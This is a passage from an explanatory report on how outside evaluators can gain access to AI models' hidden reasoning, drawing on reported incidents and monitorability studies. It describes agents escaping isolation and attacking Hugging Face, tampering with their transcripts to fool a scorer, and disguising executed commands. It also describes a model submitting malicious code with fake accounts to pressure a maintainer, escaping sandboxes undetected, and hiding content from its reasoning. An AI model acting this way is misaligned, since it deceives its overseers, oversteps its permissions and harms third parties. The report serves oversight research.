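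The auditor could then confirm that the provider had committed to that text before anyone knew about the wrong booking. But as with CoIn, the commitment would not prove that the model generated the text. To prove that, the provider would need to create the commitment inside an enclave that also ran the model.

Opening a few disputed steps would expose far less material for distillation than returning all the reasoning. It could still reveal private information, so the provider and the evaluator would need to agree beforehand on who could request an opening and whether the auditor could publish quotations.

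### Keys in escrow

A provider could also give an independent organisation the means to decrypt reasoning. Sharing its main key would be a poor way to do this, because the organisation could then read every block encrypted with that key and forge new ones.

A safer design would use a new key for each evaluation run. The provider would encrypt that key once for itself and once with the independent organisation's public key. The evaluator would hold the encrypted blocks and the organisation would be able to decrypt them, so neither could read a run without the other. The provider could limit the arrangement to approved safety tests, which would keep the model's reasoning for ordinary customers out of escrow.

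Anyone who stole the organisation's private key and had a collection of logs could read every run in them that was encrypted for that organisation, and use the reasoning for distillation. Splitting the key among three organisations, so that any two could decrypt a run together, would reduce this risk but make each audit slower and more expensive. Escrow would not show which blocks the model had received, so an auditor would still need a receipt or an attestation for that.

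## What evaluators with access to readable reasoning have reported

A few outside evaluators have read a closed model's reasoning with the provider's cooperation, usually for a short time and on terms the provider set.

### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed account concerns a hacking incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into software through a specified weakness. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

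OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigate at its offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found in about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI calls HPIM, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

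The researchers had planned to stay two days but returned twice and stayed six in total. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 in free API credits. They could question OpenAI's staff and ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

The reasoning often explained actions that a log would only have listed:

| What the agents did | What their reasoning added |
|---|---|
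| Tried to get into private Hugging Face datasets | They mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, and many already thought their own task was impossible |
| Joined the attack in their hundreds | They recognised that it was outside their task, but thought it would help the other agents |
| Tried to alter their own transcripts | In the cases the researchers saw, they wanted to fool the scorer, not people |
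| In one case, stayed out of the attack | The agent had judged it malicious and decided to avoid it |
| Ran a command that should have printed "REAL" and got "SPOOFTEST" | The agent was testing a way to disguise its commands, and was pleased that it worked |

Evaluators would have learned some of this without the reasoning, because the agents discussed their plans in more than 70,000 messages and files. The reasoning was probably most useful for understanding the agent that stayed out of the attack. Without it, that agent might have looked as if it had never noticed the attack.

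The agents had found a way to disguise commands, so that a transcript showed one command while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts contained such substitutions, all of them apparently small tests. An evaluator who could see only the actions would have had a false record and, at best, a strange output as a clue.

The agents made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Wijk and colleagues are unsure why the agents assumed this, but suggest it may be because OpenAI tries not to train on its models' reasoning. Agents that expected someone to read their reasoning might have been less open.

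### Gaps in the raw transcripts

OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers saw no sign of redaction. To test whether the set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of those agents' message-board activity.

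Part of the gap came from resets of the agents' containers. A reset erased recent activity from the transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, so the transcript could match what the agent remembered and still leave out things it had done.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, probably more than the models could process at once. An investigator could read a plan near the start of a run without knowing whether the model still had it in context near the end. Raw reasoning shows what a model wrote at each step, but an investigator also needs a record of the input to each later call to tell which reasoning was carried forward.

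OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted HPIM after the incident, so the researchers couldn't run it. They couldn't fork a run to test whether removing a stated motive would have changed what an agent did. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Even with access to everything, including readable reasoning, the evaluators could not rule out that they had missed subtler tampering, because an agent that disguised its commands well enough would have left no obvious evidence.

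### When another model reads the reasoning

Three researchers could not read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days. They gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It once missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-looking description. GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers had a second copy of the model review the case, it suggested that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

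This was a summary of a long transcript, but a model also writes the reasoning summaries that providers return through their APIs, at least at Anthropic, and could make a similar omission there. Suppose the hidden reasoning before the taxi booking included "I haven't checked the time zone, but I'll book it anyway", and the summarizer wrote only that the model was calculating a pickup time. The summary would be accurate but would leave out the one sentence an evaluator needed. An evaluator with only the summary could not go back to the original text, as Wijk and colleagues could when an account seemed wrong.

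Counts from raw reasoning also depend on the search criteria. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer, found around 50%.

### What the public could read

The researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published version, citing intellectual property, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked them with curly brackets. Readers of the public report therefore rely partly on paraphrases of reasoning that the researchers saw in raw form.

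OpenAI could also remove any other non-public information. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions, apart from those marked in the text. This helps readers know when something important is missing, even if they can't learn what it is.

One commenter on the report's page on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, argued against calling the investigation independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and decline to invite the same people again. The commenter wanted the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a crash. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the researchers come back for more data.

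Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The critics do not identify a finding that OpenAI suppressed. Still, even with access to readable reasoning, an evaluator who needs the provider's permission for the next investigation has a reason to be gentle in this one.

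### Mythos 5 and its explanations

The UK AI Security Institute had its own incident that month. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a hacking test. According to its *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026), the institute had run the test 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the internet.

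Nine of the ten were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic applies to its general releases. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

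Network traffic revealed this incident, and the reasoning became useful later, when UK AISI wanted to know why the model had done it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in a simulation and studied what the model did and how it reasoned. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

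An evaluator who saw only the reasoning might have concluded that Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake about where it was. Its answers to the direct questions make that harder to believe. They don't establish what drove the attacks, since a model may judge a situation differently when asked about it than during a task, but the belief stated in the reasoning is at least an unreliable explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

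The abstract does not specify whether the reasoning was raw or summarised. This could matter for the finding, because a summary might make a weak justification sound better than it was, or leave out a doubt that appeared in the raw reasoning.

### Monitoring with and without reasoning

In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR tested what readable reasoning adds by giving it to some monitors and withholding it from others. An agent carries out a side task while a second model, the monitor, tries to catch it, and METR measures how often the monitor misses. In the hidden-reasoning condition, the monitor gets neither the raw reasoning nor a summary.

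METR had access to a GPT-5 API endpoint that returned visible reasoning. At OpenAI's request, METR used only OpenAI models to monitor the transcripts from that endpoint. This kept GPT-5's reasoning away from competitors' models, but it also prevented METR from learning whether another company's model would have detected more.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors reading only actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors reading the reasoning, and that longer reasoning made a model easier to monitor. To compare its own models with other developers' models, OpenAI chose three whose full reasoning was available: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. Hidden reasoning therefore also seems to limit what providers can learn about one another's models.

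In one of UK AISI's most recent tests, agents tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions without any reasoning to read. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

The 45% figure excludes the 64% of the model's runs in which it refused to try, and UK AISI was testing a pre-release version without safeguards. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The figure doesn't measure how many more escapes the monitor would have caught by reading the reasoning, but it suggests that evaluators can rely less on actions alone than they could with older models.

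### Reasoning that never gets written down

Access to reasoning should be worth more if logs of actions are becoming less informative, but the reasoning may be getting less informative too. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

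One of these properties is a model's need to write out its working. UK AISI had models answer mathematics problems without writing any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models UK AISI had tested before was about six minutes. A model that can do this much without written steps could make a fairly complicated decision in the middle of an agent run without any of it appearing in the reasoning block.

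UK AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the test doesn't show how often they would hide something unprompted.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined what causes the same two abilities. Models could do more without written reasoning if their initial training had made them better at predicting text, or if their design had been changed in certain ways. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, could increase control over what the reasoning contains, and so could training on text written by other models. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor,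 but still expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

Reasoning from today's models may be more revealing than reasoning from their successors, so evaluators negotiating with a provider have reason to seek access soon. They also have reason not to accept readable reasoning as a substitute for other access, such as being able to run the model again.

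### The terms of access

Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that hidden chains of thought make it harder to evaluate models well. Providers worry about distillation and privacy, but an evaluator needs to read only a limited number of runs.

Evaluators can also reduce the risk of leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This should reassure a provider, but outside readers still can't check conclusions that rest on material METR has promised to keep secret.

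In another arrangement, the company writes the assessment and an outsider criticises it. For example, METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and agreed with the conclusion. But Anthropic had built the case METR was judging, mostly from information that Anthropic has since published.

| Arrangement | Example | What it leaves unchecked |
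|---|---|---|
| API access with visible reasoning | METR's tests of GPT-5 | Whether the text returned is the complete reasoning |
| Work at the provider's offices | The Hugging Face investigation | Anything outside the agreed questions, dates and data |
| A search that the provider runs | OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for that investigation | Relevant runs that the search missed |
| Separate analyses by the evaluator and the provider | The Mythos 5 incident | Errors in any records that both sides used |
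| Outside review of the provider's own report | METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage | Evidence that the provider did not include |

Of these, the provider-run search is the easiest to underestimate. OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, found by looking for signs of the intrusion. That method was more likely to find agents that took part in the attack than those that only used the message board. After the researchers pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for any agent that had used the board, and the researchers substantially revised their report. They could tell that the second set was nearly complete only because they also had the messages to compare it with.

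All five arrangements involve organisations that a provider has reason to work with. A university group whose agent behaves strangely in an ordinary test has only the encrypted blocks and perhaps some summaries, and can ask for more only by writing to the provider's support address.

### What European law provides

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from the provider. Neither article mentions a model's reasoning, though both seem broad enough to cover it. They also don't specify how long providers must keep the reasoning from past runs, so it could be gone before the Commission requests it.

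Under the EU's July 2025 voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, companies that sign the safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators adequate free access to their most capable models and, where available, those models' chains of thought. Models that are no riskier than ones already shown to be safe are exempt, and "adequate" is open to interpretation. The commitment would help an evaluator run new tests with readable reasoning, but it does not oblige a provider to decrypt the blocks in an old log.
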